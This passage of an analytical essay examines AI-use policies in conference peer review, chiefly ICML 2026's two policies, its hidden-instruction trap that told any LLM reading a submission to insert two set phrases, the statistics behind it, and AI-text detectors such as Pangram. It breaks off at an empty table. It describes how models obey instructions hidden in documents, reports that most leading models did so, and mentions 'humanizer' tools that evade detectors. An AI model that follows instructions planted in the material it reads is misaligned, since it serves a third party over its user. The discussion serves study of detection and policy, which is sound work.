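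These are good reasons to keep submissions out of public chatbots, but they do not apply to a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer. CVPR and ECCV forbid reviewers to write reviews with local models too. The ban on local models rests on their other reason, that reviewers must give their "original opinions" and not comments an LLM came up with.

CVPR and ECCV forbid some uses that neither reason covers. For example, a reviewer might write an assessment in Portuguese and translate it into English with a local model. The opinions are the reviewer's own and no company has received anything, but both conferences prohibit this. ACL Rolling Review considers it reasonable to paraphrase a review with a writing tool, for instance to help reviewers who are not native speakers of English, but advises them that readers are more likely to appreciate their thoughts in their own voice, even in imperfect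 English. The vision conferences may prefer a simple ban because it is easier to explain and enforce, but it is hardest on reviewers who write in a second language.

The argument from independent judgement is stronger for the content of a review. A conference asks several people to review a paper because each may notice something that the others miss. If they all consult the same model, one of its mistakes can appear in several reviews, and the area chair may take it for agreement among experts. Kim and colleagues cite research from other fields in which AI assistance biased people's judgements and made their work more alike. They add that researchers do not yet understand these effects well in peer review.

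Conferences also want someone to be accountable for each review. All the venues that Kim and colleagues compared hold reviewers responsible for what they submit, whatever tools they used. But reviewers have less to lose than authors, who sign their papers, because only the organisers can hold an anonymous reviewer to account, and the reviewer may never work for them again. To change this, CVPR planned in 2026 to give the chairs of related conferences data on the quality and punctuality of each reviewer's work.

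Accountability can also be an argument against a ban. If reviewers answer for every sentence, it matters less how they produced it. ICLR 2026 and QIP take roughly this position. As with authors, accountability works for errors anyone can check, but less well for a plausible complaint the reviewer never thought about, because nobody can prove that the reviewer doesn't believe it.

Authors may also object to having their papers fed to an LLM. Most conferences decide this for them. ECCV, for instance, tells authors that it has instructed its committee not to upload submissions to an LLM or process them with one. ICML asked the authors instead. Agarwal and colleagues describe author consent as "colliding with preferred reviewer workflows". An author may regard a reviewer's ordinary working method as a misuse of the paper.

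The usual reply to these arguments is that reviewers need the help. The blogger leimao writes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that the workload was higher than expected and took time from the working day and weekends. Others use LLMs every day and see no reason not to use them for reviewing. A reviewer who blogs as xz-liu writes in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* that they chose the permissive policy because opposing it would have been "intellectually dishonest" for someone who works on LLMs. ICML later named xz-liu one of its best reviewers. In the same round, xz-liu received a hostile review that an LLM appeared to have amplified, and became less comfortable with the practice.

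Human reviewers miss errors that an LLM can find. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which the organisers put a deliberate flaw in a test paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it, whereas GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far more capable.

This evidence is about correctness and does not justify letting an LLM decide whether a finding is important. A conference could therefore allow reviewers to check proofs and calculations with an LLM but forbid them to ask it for an opinion of the paper. ACL Rolling Review comes close to this policy by accepting proof-checking tools. AISTATS and ISCA ban both uses.

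### ICML 2026's two policies

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains how the organisers came to replace the previous year's ban. The program chairs and the chairs of the position paper track first agreed that reviewers must not delegate evaluating a paper or writing a review to an LLM. Several senior researchers then approached them. Some thought earlier bans had been unrealistic, and others worried about the damage done by reviewers who let an LLM do their work. The chairs wrote two rules because they concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field.

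Under Policy A, the conservative policy, reviewers could not use LLMs at any stage. ICML made an exception only for "inadvertent use" in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers, which now often contain an LLM.

Under Policy B, the permissive policy, reviewers could give the paper to a "privacy-compliant" LLM and use it to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their reviews. They could not delegate "judgement and critique of the paper" to it. ICML published examples of allowed and forbidden uses, but some common uses are on neither list.

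| Use of an LLM | Permissive policy |
|---|---|
| Answer clarifying questions about the paper | Allowed |
| Explain background concepts | Allowed |
| Find related work and overlaps with it | Allowed |
| Polish the finished review | Allowed |
| Summarise the paper | Forbidden |
| Assess quality or significance | Forbidden |
| Identify strengths and weaknesses | Forbidden |
| Suggest key points or questions for the authors | Forbidden |
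| Outline or write the review | Forbidden |
| Check technical correctness | Not mentioned |
| Expand notes into full text | Not mentioned |
| Help to evaluate the authors' reply | Not mentioned |

The most serious gap in ICML's policy is that it did not tell reviewers whether they could use an LLM to check a paper's correctness. Kim and colleagues count checking technical correctness among the uses that the policy did not explicitly address. A reviewer who asks an LLM whether the third step of a proof follows from the second could call this a clarifying question, but if the LLM finds that the step is wrong, it has identified a weakness. Reviewers rarely notice planted errors, so checking correctness may be the most valuable thing an LLM could do for them.

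The ban on summaries is also hard to apply, because reviewers could ask what individual passages mean until the answers added up to a summary. The organisers' purpose is clearer from the workflow they recommended. The reviewer first reads the paper, asking the LLM about the mathematics and related work along the way. Without the LLM, the reviewer then writes the summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, forms an overall judgement with three main reasons for it, and drafts questions for the authors. After that, the reviewer uses the LLM again to polish the text, watching for embellishments and invented claims.

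A reviewer who follows these steps forms an opinion before the LLM can suggest one, but nobody else can check the order in which the reviewer worked. ICLR's 2027 rule makes much the same sequence mandatory by requiring reviewers to submit what they wrote before polishing.

ICML listed three kinds of privacy-compliant tool: enterprise or institutional subscriptions, consumer subscriptions whose user has explicitly opted out of training, and models that reviewers host themselves. The same chatbot could therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on one setting in the reviewer's account. Agarwal and colleagues admitted they could not realistically enforce this requirement and would have to trust reviewers, as conferences have always trusted them to keep papers confidential.

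Both policies required reviewers to read the entire main body of the paper, but not the appendices. Both also held reviewers responsible for the whole review and allowed them to be penalized for hallucinated content or poor work.

### The surveys behind the policies

The organisers based many of these details on two anonymous surveys of ICML 2025 reviewers. They ran both in November 2025, a few weeks before announcing the policies.

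For the first survey, the organisers wrote to 1,100 randomly chosen reviewers and received 150 answers. The survey offered a choice between a policy that allowed limited LLM use but no uploading of submissions, and one that allowed uploading. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The organisers then wrote to 500 other reviewers, offering a choice between a complete ban and a policy close to the eventual Policy B, and received 74 answers.

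In the second survey, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred the ban as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required the ban for their own papers and half would have allowed LLMs. The organisers had reminded them that authors who required the ban would have to accept it as reviewers too, and respondents overwhelmingly considered this condition fair.

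The organisers also asked people who preferred the permissive policy whether they would obey a ban. They took the answers to suggest that violations would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but warned that the question was hypothetical and that people might give the answer that made them look better. People who answer a survey may also be more conscientious than those who do not.

Both surveys asked what respondents would use an LLM for. About 70% were likely or very likely to use one to polish text they had written, by far the most common answer. Clarifying concepts and searching for related work came next, and the permissive policy allowed all three. Summarising came fourth, but the organisers forbade it because they wanted people to make the assessments. In a separate question, about 40% indicated that they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, if they could not use an LLM for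 help with writing.

That last answer seems to have settled whether to allow polishing, which the organisers had been unsure about. They knew that allowing it would make the policy harder to enforce, since some detection tools cannot distinguish a polished review from a generated one, but they allowed it to avoid losing reviewers.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ridiculed the procedure in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He noted that only 15% of the people contacted had answered the survey behind the two policies, and he was not sure what their answers measured. In his view, the organisers had presented an arbitrary decision as "objective quantitative social science" and then punished people for breaking the resulting rules. He sees this as part of a larger problem, in which program committees that used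 to be small groups meeting to discuss every paper have become bureaucracies that respond to each failure of peer review with more procedure.

He is right that the sample was weak. With 74 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for a result of 40% and about 10 for a result of 30%, so the survey could not show which policy was more popular. The organisers acknowledged the "large error bars" and concluded only that the field was divided. But error bars do not account for the 426 people who did not answer, and people with strong feelings about LLMs were probably more likely to reply.

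This matters less than Recht suggests for the decision to have two policies, because the organisers only needed to know that a substantial number of people wanted each one, and people could then choose between them. The decision about polishing, however, applied to everyone under the permissive policy, and it relied on a small group of respondents' predictions about their own behaviour.

### How ICML matched papers with reviewers

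Authors submitting a paper to the main track either required the conservative policy or allowed both. They could not insist on a reviewer who used an LLM. If they required the conservative policy, any of them who were also reviewers had to be willing to follow it. The organisers added this condition to make sure these papers would have enough reviewers.

Reviewers then stated whether they preferred the conservative policy, preferred the permissive one, or would accept either. The organisers gave each reviewer one policy for all their assigned papers. Those who preferred the conservative policy always got it. Those who preferred the permissive policy could be moved to the conservative one, but the matching software avoided this where possible. Papers whose authors required the conservative policy went only to reviewers with that policy, and all other papers could go to any reviewer.

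Suppose Lena and Omar submit a paper and require the conservative policy, and there are three candidate reviewers. Priya prefers the conservative policy, Tomas accepts either, and Yuki prefers the permissive one. Priya can review the paper. Tomas can review it only if the organisers give him the conservative policy, which would also bar him from using an LLM on any other paper he reviews. Yuki cannot review it unless the organisers override her preference. Omar, who is also a reviewer, must be willing to review his assigned papers without an LLM, even if he would prefer to use one.

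If Lena and Omar had allowed both policies, all three could have reviewed their paper. Yuki could have given it to a privacy-compliant LLM and asked what a symbol meant, but Priya could not have. ICML showed each reviewer's policy only to that reviewer, so neither Lena and Omar nor the area chair would have known which reviewer was following which policy. An area chair who noticed signs of LLM polishing in a review therefore could not tell whether the reviewer had broken a rule.

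Authors required the conservative policy for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track, or 29.4%. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom the organisers asked in advance, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% accepted either. Area chairs invited another 486 people during the reviewing period, and all of them had to follow the conservative policy.

The surveys had suggested much more support for a ban. About half of the respondents said they would require the conservative policy as authors, and about 40% strongly preferred it as reviewers. Both figures differ from the real ones by more than chance would explain, even in a small sample. Opponents of LLMs may have been more willing to respond. The decisions also differed, because a real paper's authors had to agree on one choice that would bind all the reviewers among them.

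The framework worked only because half of the reviewers were willing to accept either policy. Main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, about 3.8 per paper and 5.2 per reviewer. At those rates, the papers that required the conservative policy needed nearly 27,000 reviews, but the 2,726 reviewers who preferred that policy could supply only about 14,000. Most of the rest had to come from reviewers who accepted either policy. Some of them may have accepted both only because a co-author had required the conservative policy for a joint paper.

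63% of ICML reviewers worked under the conservative policy. Kim and colleagues list no group of reviewers who preferred the permissive policy and were moved to the conservative one. If there were none, the organisers must have assigned the conservative policy to roughly nine in ten of the reviewers who accepted either. This was convenient for the organisers because a reviewer who may not use an LLM can review any paper.

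Only about a quarter of the reviewers under the ban had asked for it. Most had only agreed to accept it. The organisers had expected fewer conflicts over enforcement than at earlier conferences because they thought reviewers would largely be opting in to the ban. ICML later caught several hundred reviewers breaking it.

ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on using LLMs. Its ethics rules counted breaking the LLM policy as neglect of duty for both reviewers and area chairs, but ICML addressed its two policies to reviewers and assigned neither to area chairs, so it was unclear what area chairs were allowed to do. Other conferences' rules cover area chairs explicitly. CVPR and ECCV apply their bans to area chairs' meta-reviews as well, ICLR 2026 required area chairs to disclose LLM use, and ACL Rolling Review requires them to write any meaningful argument themselves.

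Authors who required the conservative policy could expect that no reviewer would give their paper to an LLM. The area chair had a general duty of confidentiality but no instruction about LLMs, and this omission weakened the protection ICML offered authors.

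## Detecting forbidden use in reviews with hidden instructions: ICML 2026

Reviewers read papers on their own computers, so a conference cannot see whether they consult an LLM. To enforce its conservative policy, ICML 2026 hid an instruction in every submission's PDF that told any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. ICML treated a review containing both phrases as evidence of a violation if the reviewer had agreed not to use an LLM. In March 2026, it rejected 497 papers because of such reviews.

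Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, published in the journal *PLOS ONE*. One of the four authors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair and led the operation there.

### Why the phrases are random

In the original version of the method, the organisers draw up a long list of candidate phrases. For each review, they pick one at random and hide an instruction in the paper's PDF telling an LLM to use that phrase in its review. A reviewer reading the PDF sees nothing unusual, but if they upload it to an LLM and ask for a review, the output is likely to contain the phrase. The organisers then check each submitted review for its assigned phrase.

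Organisers could search reviews for words that LLMs overuse instead of using hidden instructions. Rao and colleagues reject this approach because a reviewer who naturally writes like an LLM would repeatedly come under suspicion. People's style also changes, partly because they read a lot of machine-written text, so old reviews are a poor guide to how people write now.

A random choice avoids both problems because a reviewer's habits cannot affect it. Suppose the list has 1,000 phrases, and Ana, who never uses an LLM, puts one of them in every review. The organisers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that phrase for any given review. If her review contains five phrases from the list, the chance that they picked one of the five is 5 in 1,000. The organisers can work this out by counting the listed phrases in her review, without knowing how Ana or anyone else usually writes.

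Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of phrase. The first was a stock opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect", put together from a few options for each part. The second was a technical term from the 1,000 rarest keywords in ICLR 2024 submissions. The third was a citation of a nonexistent paper, made from a common American surname and a year between 2014 and 2024.

| Hidden phrase | Possible phrases | LLM included it in the review | Marked reviews caught at a 1% risk of any false accusation |
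|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 100% |
| Stock opening | 1,200 | 80–96% | 4–6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 0% |

For the third column, the researchers hid the instructions in white text and had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with OpenAI's o1-mini, review up to 100 ICLR 2024 submissions each. The invented citation worked best, appearing in 98.6% of reviews on average. It remained at least 94% of the time after another LLM rewrote the review. ChatGPT also included it in 89% of its reviews of 52 grant proposals, so funding agencies could use the method too.

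The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. ICML ran its own experiments shortly before its January 2026 submission deadline, and most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

### Limiting the risk of a false accusation

The last column of the table depends on how the organisers control errors. A test's false positive rate is the share of innocent reviews that it flags. Even a low rate can lead a conference that tests tens of thousands of reviews to accuse many innocent people. Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, for randomly chosen technical terms. One version of the test wrongly flagged 0.48% of the reviews, which was well below the 5% limit they had set but still amounted to about 48 reviews.

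They therefore aimed to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of flagging even one innocent review among all those tested. The usual method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk equally among the tests. If a conference accepts a 5% risk overall and tests about 10,000 reviews, the limit for each review is about 1 in 200,000. But with 109,989 possible citations, the chance of a coincidence in a review that contains just one of them is already 1 in 109,989. This exceeds the limit, so the conference could never flag anyone. The more refined Holm-Bonferroni correction fails for the same reason.

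Dividing the risk equally is wasteful because most reviews contain none of the listed phrases, and such a review cannot match by accident. Rao and colleagues instead add up the actual risks. If a human-written review contains three of the listed phrases, its risk is 3 divided by the length of the list. The probability of at least one false accusation can be no larger than the sum of these risks:

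family-wise error rate ≤ (total number of listed phrases found in all reviews) ÷ (length of the list)

The ICLR 2021 reviews contained an average of 0.032 of the possible citations each, or about 320 in total. Dividing this by 109,989 gives a risk of about 0.3% for the entire conference, so the organisers could check every review and stay below 1%. Technical terms are much more common. The same reviews contained about 4.6 of the 1,000 terms each, or nearly 46,000 in total, while a 1% risk would permit a total of only 10.

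When the total is too high, the organisers leave some reviews or phrases out of the test until it is low enough. They must do this before looking up which phrase belongs to which review, so that this information can't influence what they leave out. When the phrases are technical terms, they have to leave out so much that they catch almost nobody.

To check the calculation, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 marked LLM reviews into the ICLR 2021 reviews, and did the same with 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. When they controlled the family-wise error rate, they flagged no reviews from either conference by mistake. With invented citations, they still caught 92 of the 100 marked reviews when they lowered the permitted risk to 0.1%.

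### ICML's two phrases

ICML changed the method by using two phrases per paper, which Agarwal and colleagues drew at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They hid an instruction to include both in the review. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *How ICML 2026 Used Prompt Injection to Trap Automated Reviewers* gives one pair that reviewers found. The first phrase was "A notable domain outlined by the manuscript", and the second introduced the paper as addressing a fundamental issue. Both are stilted but harmless, whereas an invented citation would have put a false reference into the reviews of people under the permissive policy, who were allowed to give the paper to an LLM.

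ICML automatically screened the reviews for the two phrases, and a person then read every flagged review. After announcing the results, the organisers reported a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for all reviews under the conservative policy.

They published this figure without the calculation behind it, but an example shows how such a low risk is possible. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains 170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2, or about 14.4 billion, pairs. The chance that ICML picked one given pair for a paper is therefore about 7 in 100 billion. If a human-written review happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary, they form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and the chance that one of these is the paper's own pair is about 2 in a billion. Reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. If each contained eight dictionary phrases, the risk of even one false match would be about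 1 in 10,000.

Eight dictionary phrases per review is probably too many if the dictionary's other phrases are as awkward as the two above. With only two in each review, the risk would be 28 times smaller.

A single hidden phrase would not have been enough. In the same example, a review with eight dictionary phrases would have an 8 in 170,000 chance of matching it by accident. Across 53,000 reviews, ICML could expect two or three false matches, each of which might have led it to reject an innocent reviewer's paper.

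ICML picked one pair of phrases for each paper, so all of a paper's reviewers had the same pair, whereas Rao and colleagues picked a new phrase for each review. Sharing phrases does not weaken the guarantee, because the sum of the individual risks is still an upper limit on the overall risk.

The calculation covers only matches that occur by chance. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it in the review, perhaps to warn the area chair, would have matched both phrases without using an LLM. The organisers had people check every flagged review to catch such cases. There were fewer than a thousand flagged reviews, and no statistical test could have replaced the check, though Recht mocked the organisers in Theory of Computing Report for doing it by hand.

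### What ICML found

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, which is about 1.5% of the reviews under the conservative policy and between 4% and 5% of the reviewers. It deleted all the flagged reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted their other reviews too.

Only reciprocal reviewers could also have a paper rejected over a flagged review. Every paper must have a nominated reciprocal reviewer, and ICML rejected the paper if that person had written a flagged review. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of 398 reciprocal reviewers, so some of them must have been nominated for more than one paper.

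The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. The first version of the March 18 announcement wrongly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and ICML corrected this on March 26.

ICML could have imposed a harsher penalty. Its ethics rules allow it to reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects their duties, and breaking the LLM policy counts as neglect. These rules are "not limited to reciprocal reviewers", so ICML could also have rejected papers by some of the other 108 people. Recht writes that ICML rejected all papers by the people it caught, but the announcement mentions only the narrower penalty.

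The operation also disrupted reviewing for people who had followed the rules. Reviews had been due on March 12, and authors and reviewers were to start discussing them on March 24. ICML announced the penalties between these dates, and area chairs who had lost reviews might have to find new reviewers quickly. Agarwal and colleagues expected some reviewers whose own papers had been rejected to stop responding. They said they regretted the disruption and had offered the area chairs support.

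They also acknowledged that some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. ICML's main-track papers received about 3.8 reviews each, so reviewers may have written nearly 1,900 reviews of the rejected papers, more than twice the number ICML deleted for breaking the policy.

### What a flagged review proves

The risk of even one false match was 1 in 10,000, so it is very unlikely that any of the 795 reviews contained its two phrases by accident. In each case, someone had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM and put some of its output in the review.

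The phrases do not show how much of the review the LLM wrote. A reviewer might have copied all of it from a chatbot, or written a review and had an LLM with access to the paper improve it. The conservative policy prohibits both. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged around 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, or nearly 1,000 reviews. Some of these reviewers had presumably let an LLM write the review, which was forbidden. Others may have used one only to polish their text, which was allowed, and missed the odd phrases the LLM added. ICML could not distinguish these cases by the phrases alone, and it penalised nobody under the permissive policy.

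The absence of the phrases from a review is little evidence that the reviewer followed the rules. Agarwal and colleagues write that the method is easy to get around, especially once people know about it, and that it may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". The method was public for almost the entire review period, and one reviewer posted on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum, that every paper in their batch contained such an instruction. The people ICML caught had either missed this news or not taken it seriously.

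LLMs that ignored the instructions explain only a small part of what ICML missed. If LLMs followed the instructions 80% of the time, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 1,000 reviews taken more or less directly from an LLM. But in an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of the reviewers under the conservative policy admitted to using an LLM, about five times the share that ICML caught. Most of them must have used it in ways that didn't put the phrases in their reviews.

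The method also may not work for long. It depends on LLMs following instructions they find in a document. Attackers can exploit this behaviour, so AI developers have good reason to train it out of their models. Several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey praised ICML's method but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could avoid it.

### Were the penalties fair?

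Agarwal and colleagues justified the penalties mainly by pointing out that the reviewers had broken a promise. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one. OpenReview displayed each reviewer's policy on their reviewing page and reminded them of it on every paper. On the review form, ICML asked reviewers to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and to acknowledge that breaking it "can lead to desk rejection of my own submissions".

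This answers part of Recht's criticism. He calls the operation a "sting" and ridicules the idea that anyone had violated a sacred agreement, since ICML had assigned many reviewers to one policy or the other more or less arbitrarily. Most reviewers under the ban had not asked for it, but they could have requested the permissive policy in advance, and anyone who later decided to use an LLM still had to make a false statement on the form. Authors who had required a review without LLMs were relying on that statement.

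The effect on co-authors is much harder to defend. A paper may have many authors, and ICML rejected it even if only one of them had used an LLM in a review. ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of submissions overall, so if the 497 rejected papers were typical, about 130 would otherwise have been accepted. In many cases, most of the people who lost a publication had done nothing wrong.

Before the deadline, Agarwal and colleagues had warned the heads of research groups that "cascading desk rejections" could eliminate several papers at once, and urged them to work closely with all their co-authors. This advice makes some sense for hidden instructions that authors put in their own papers, since any co-author can inspect the file before submission, but much less for reviews, because ICML forbids reviewers to share or discuss the papers they are reviewing. A professor who checked how a student was reviewing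 a paper would be inviting the student to break another rule.

A better justification is that authors owe the conference some reviewing for each paper they submit. They nominate one of themselves to do it, and ICML reviews their paper in return. If that person promises not to use an LLM and then hands the work to one, the authors have broken the agreement, and somebody else may have to write the missing review. This explains why ICML rejected only the papers for which the reviewer had been nominated, not every paper the reviewer had co-written. But the penalty is severe for someone who wrote one flagged review and several honest ones. As far as ICML could tell, about nine in ten of the reviewers it caught had used an LLM in no more than half of their reviews.

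ICML could have barred the reviewers from submitting papers the following year. Their current co-authors would have kept their papers, and prospective collaborators could have taken the ban into account. But the ban would be a weaker deterrent for students who expect to leave the field, and ICML would have had to let through papers whose authors had not done their share of the reviewing.

Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a summary of a news report in *Nature*, quotes a critic who thought that the penalties would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and that people would avoid policies that ban AI. It would do no harm if reviewers who want to use an LLM said so and chose the permissive policy, but ICML staffed the conservative policy largely with people who accepted either one. If those people now decide that accepting the ban is too risky, ICML may no longer be able to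 offer authors a review without LLMs.

Others thought ICML was punishing the wrong thing. The reviewer xz-liu wants conferences to remove careless and hostile reviewers whether or not they used an LLM, because such people would write destructive reviews anyway and an LLM only helps them write more. Agarwal and colleagues conceded that reviewers can fall short in many ways and that they had looked at only one. A broken promise is much easier to prove than a careless review, which may be why ICML started with broken promises.

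Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, took the case as a sign that researchers need clear guidance on using AI responsibly, according to an extract of the *Nature* report posted on Library Learning Space (2026). Clearer guidance would have helped reviewers under the permissive policy, which left several common uses undefined. It probably would not have made much difference to the reviewers ICML punished, because they were not allowed to use an LLM at all.

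### Objections to the hidden instructions

ICML forbids authors to hide instructions for LLMs in their papers, but the organisers hid such instructions in every paper themselves. They say the purpose matters. In 2025, when they condemned hidden requests for good reviews, they already accepted hidden text for detecting LLM use. On February 14, 2026, two days after the review period began, they added to the reviewer instructions that they would not penalise authors whose hidden text only tried to detect LLM use by reviewers. Authors therefore learned of this exception only after they had submitted their papers.

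This makes the charge of hypocrisy fairly weak, but the practice can still harm authors. A reviewer who finds hidden text cannot easily tell who put it there. The reviewer who posted on Reddit was about to report the first paper for prompt injection before deciding to check the others. A reviewer who had checked only one paper might have accused its authors of an offence for which ICML can reject everything they submitted. The organisers know which instructions they added and can dismiss such a report, but they cannot undo a low score from a reviewer who decided that the authors were cheating and did not report it.

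This problem came up again when NeurIPS put hidden instructions in its 2026 papers, after Shah shared the method with its organisers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise individual papers, but this helps only if the reviewers ask.

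Auer mainly objects that a trap "presumes bad faith" and treats reviewers as suspects, which damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, considers hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some problematic submissions but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because they are the most visible point of failure.

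Agarwal and colleagues also appealed to trust but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that researchers can keep trusting each other only if conferences act against people who break agreed rules. Shah told The Transmitter that there had been "overwhelming support" for the operation and that people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text without making any effort. He gave no figures for this support, and people who have just had a paper rejected may not want to complain in public.

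Atito also said she had found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in her own submission. If this means that NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, it gave up the random choice that the method's guarantee depends on. One of the phrases The Transmitter lists is "The claims of the paper", which many people would write without an LLM. A reviewer who often uses that phrase would match it in review after review, as Rao and colleagues had warned. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective.

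## Detecting machine-written reviews with text classifiers

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates from a passage's wording whether an LLM wrote it. Anyone can run a detector on reviews that are already online, whereas ICML had to hide its instructions in the papers before reviewing began. In November 2025, a company ran a detector on every ICLR 2026 review.

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text is more likely to come from one. Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, instead use neural networks trained on large collections of human- and machine-written text. Both kinds usually compute a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written.

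### What an error rate means for a single review

A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but also lowers recall, the share of machine-written reviews that the detector catches. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for Pangram's EditLens model. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, EditLens caught 95.6% of the machine-written ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught only 60.6%.

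A detector with a 1% false positive rate can still lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. Suppose the conference receives 90,000 reviews, about as many as the main track of ICML 2026, and humans wrote half of them. The detector would wrongly flag 450 of these 45,000 reviews. If it also caught 95% of the machine-written half, it would correctly flag 42,750 reviews, so about 99% of the flagged reviews would be machine-written.

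This last figure depends on the base rate, the share of all reviews that are machine-written. If the base rate is 2% instead of 50%, the same detector catches 1,710 of the 1,800 machine-written reviews and flags 882 of the 88,200 human-written ones. About a third of the accused reviewers are then innocent, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed. Program chairs rarely know the base rate, so they cannot tell how likely a flagged reviewer is to be guilty.

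ICML's hidden phrases avoided this problem because the organisers set the error rate in advance, keeping the risk of even one false match at 1 in 10,000. To match that across 45,000 human-written reviews, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 450 million. Nobody could confirm such a rate, because the test would require hundreds of millions of reviews known to be written by humans. Developers have to estimate a detector's error rate from samples, which may not resemble the next conference's reviews.

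### Pangram's audit of ICLR 2026

Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews he received from ICLR 2026. He offered a bounty on social media to anyone who would analyse the conference's papers and reviews, and Pangram, which sells AI-detection tools, accepted. The company published its results in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), which ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt such tools. Pangram benefits if conferences believe that they have a serious problem and that its product can detect it.

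Pangram analysed 19,490 papers and about 75,800 reviews. It used EditLens to sort the reviews into five categories: fully human-written, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half showed some AI involvement.

As a check, the company ran EditLens on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT. There were more than 10,000 of these, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). EditLens classed 12 as edited by AI and none as fully generated. Finding no fully generated reviews in a sample of this size is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or about 23 wrongly flagged reviews at ICLR 2026. False positives on purely human text therefore cannot explain the total of 15,899.

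The reviews classed as fully generated were longer than the others, while edited reviews were about as long as human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had three LLMs review ICLR 2026 papers in a separate experiment. Human reviews averaged 454 words, while the three models' averages ranged from 1,893 to 3,447. But a reviewer can ask an LLM for a shorter text, so normal length is weak evidence that a person wrote a review.

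Fully generated reviews also had higher scores, averaging about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones. Emi concluded that reviewers had let the LLM judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because polishing alone would not change the scores. This doesn't follow, since reviewers who use LLMs may already be more lenient. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, points out that earlier analyses by members of the field had found machine-written reviews harsher.

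*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram's labels to compare how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, and AI scores did so 71% of the time. The AI scores may have been less informative. But ICLR had told area chairs which reviews its own detectors had flagged, so the area chairs may have given those reviews less weight.

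### Reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished

To enforce a rule like ICML's permissive policy, a conference has to distinguish reviews polished by an LLM from reviews generated by one. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can do this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. Nihar Shah, a coauthor, led ICML's operation with hidden instructions.

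The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, when no LLM could have helped, and used seven LLMs to produce other versions. For some, they gave the LLM only the paper and the reviewing guidelines. For others, they added the key points of a human review for it to expand into a full text. For the polished versions, they gave it only the finished human review, with instructions to preserve the meaning and technical content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. They also ran 2,000 reviews through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, which brought the total to 50,156.

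The table shows the share of reviews each of the five detectors labelled AI-generated, for the part of the data with newer models and more varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", and the researchers counted mixed texts as human to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

| Detector | Generated from the paper and guidelines | Expanded from a reviewer's points | Human, polished by an LLM | Human only |
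|---|---|---|---|---|
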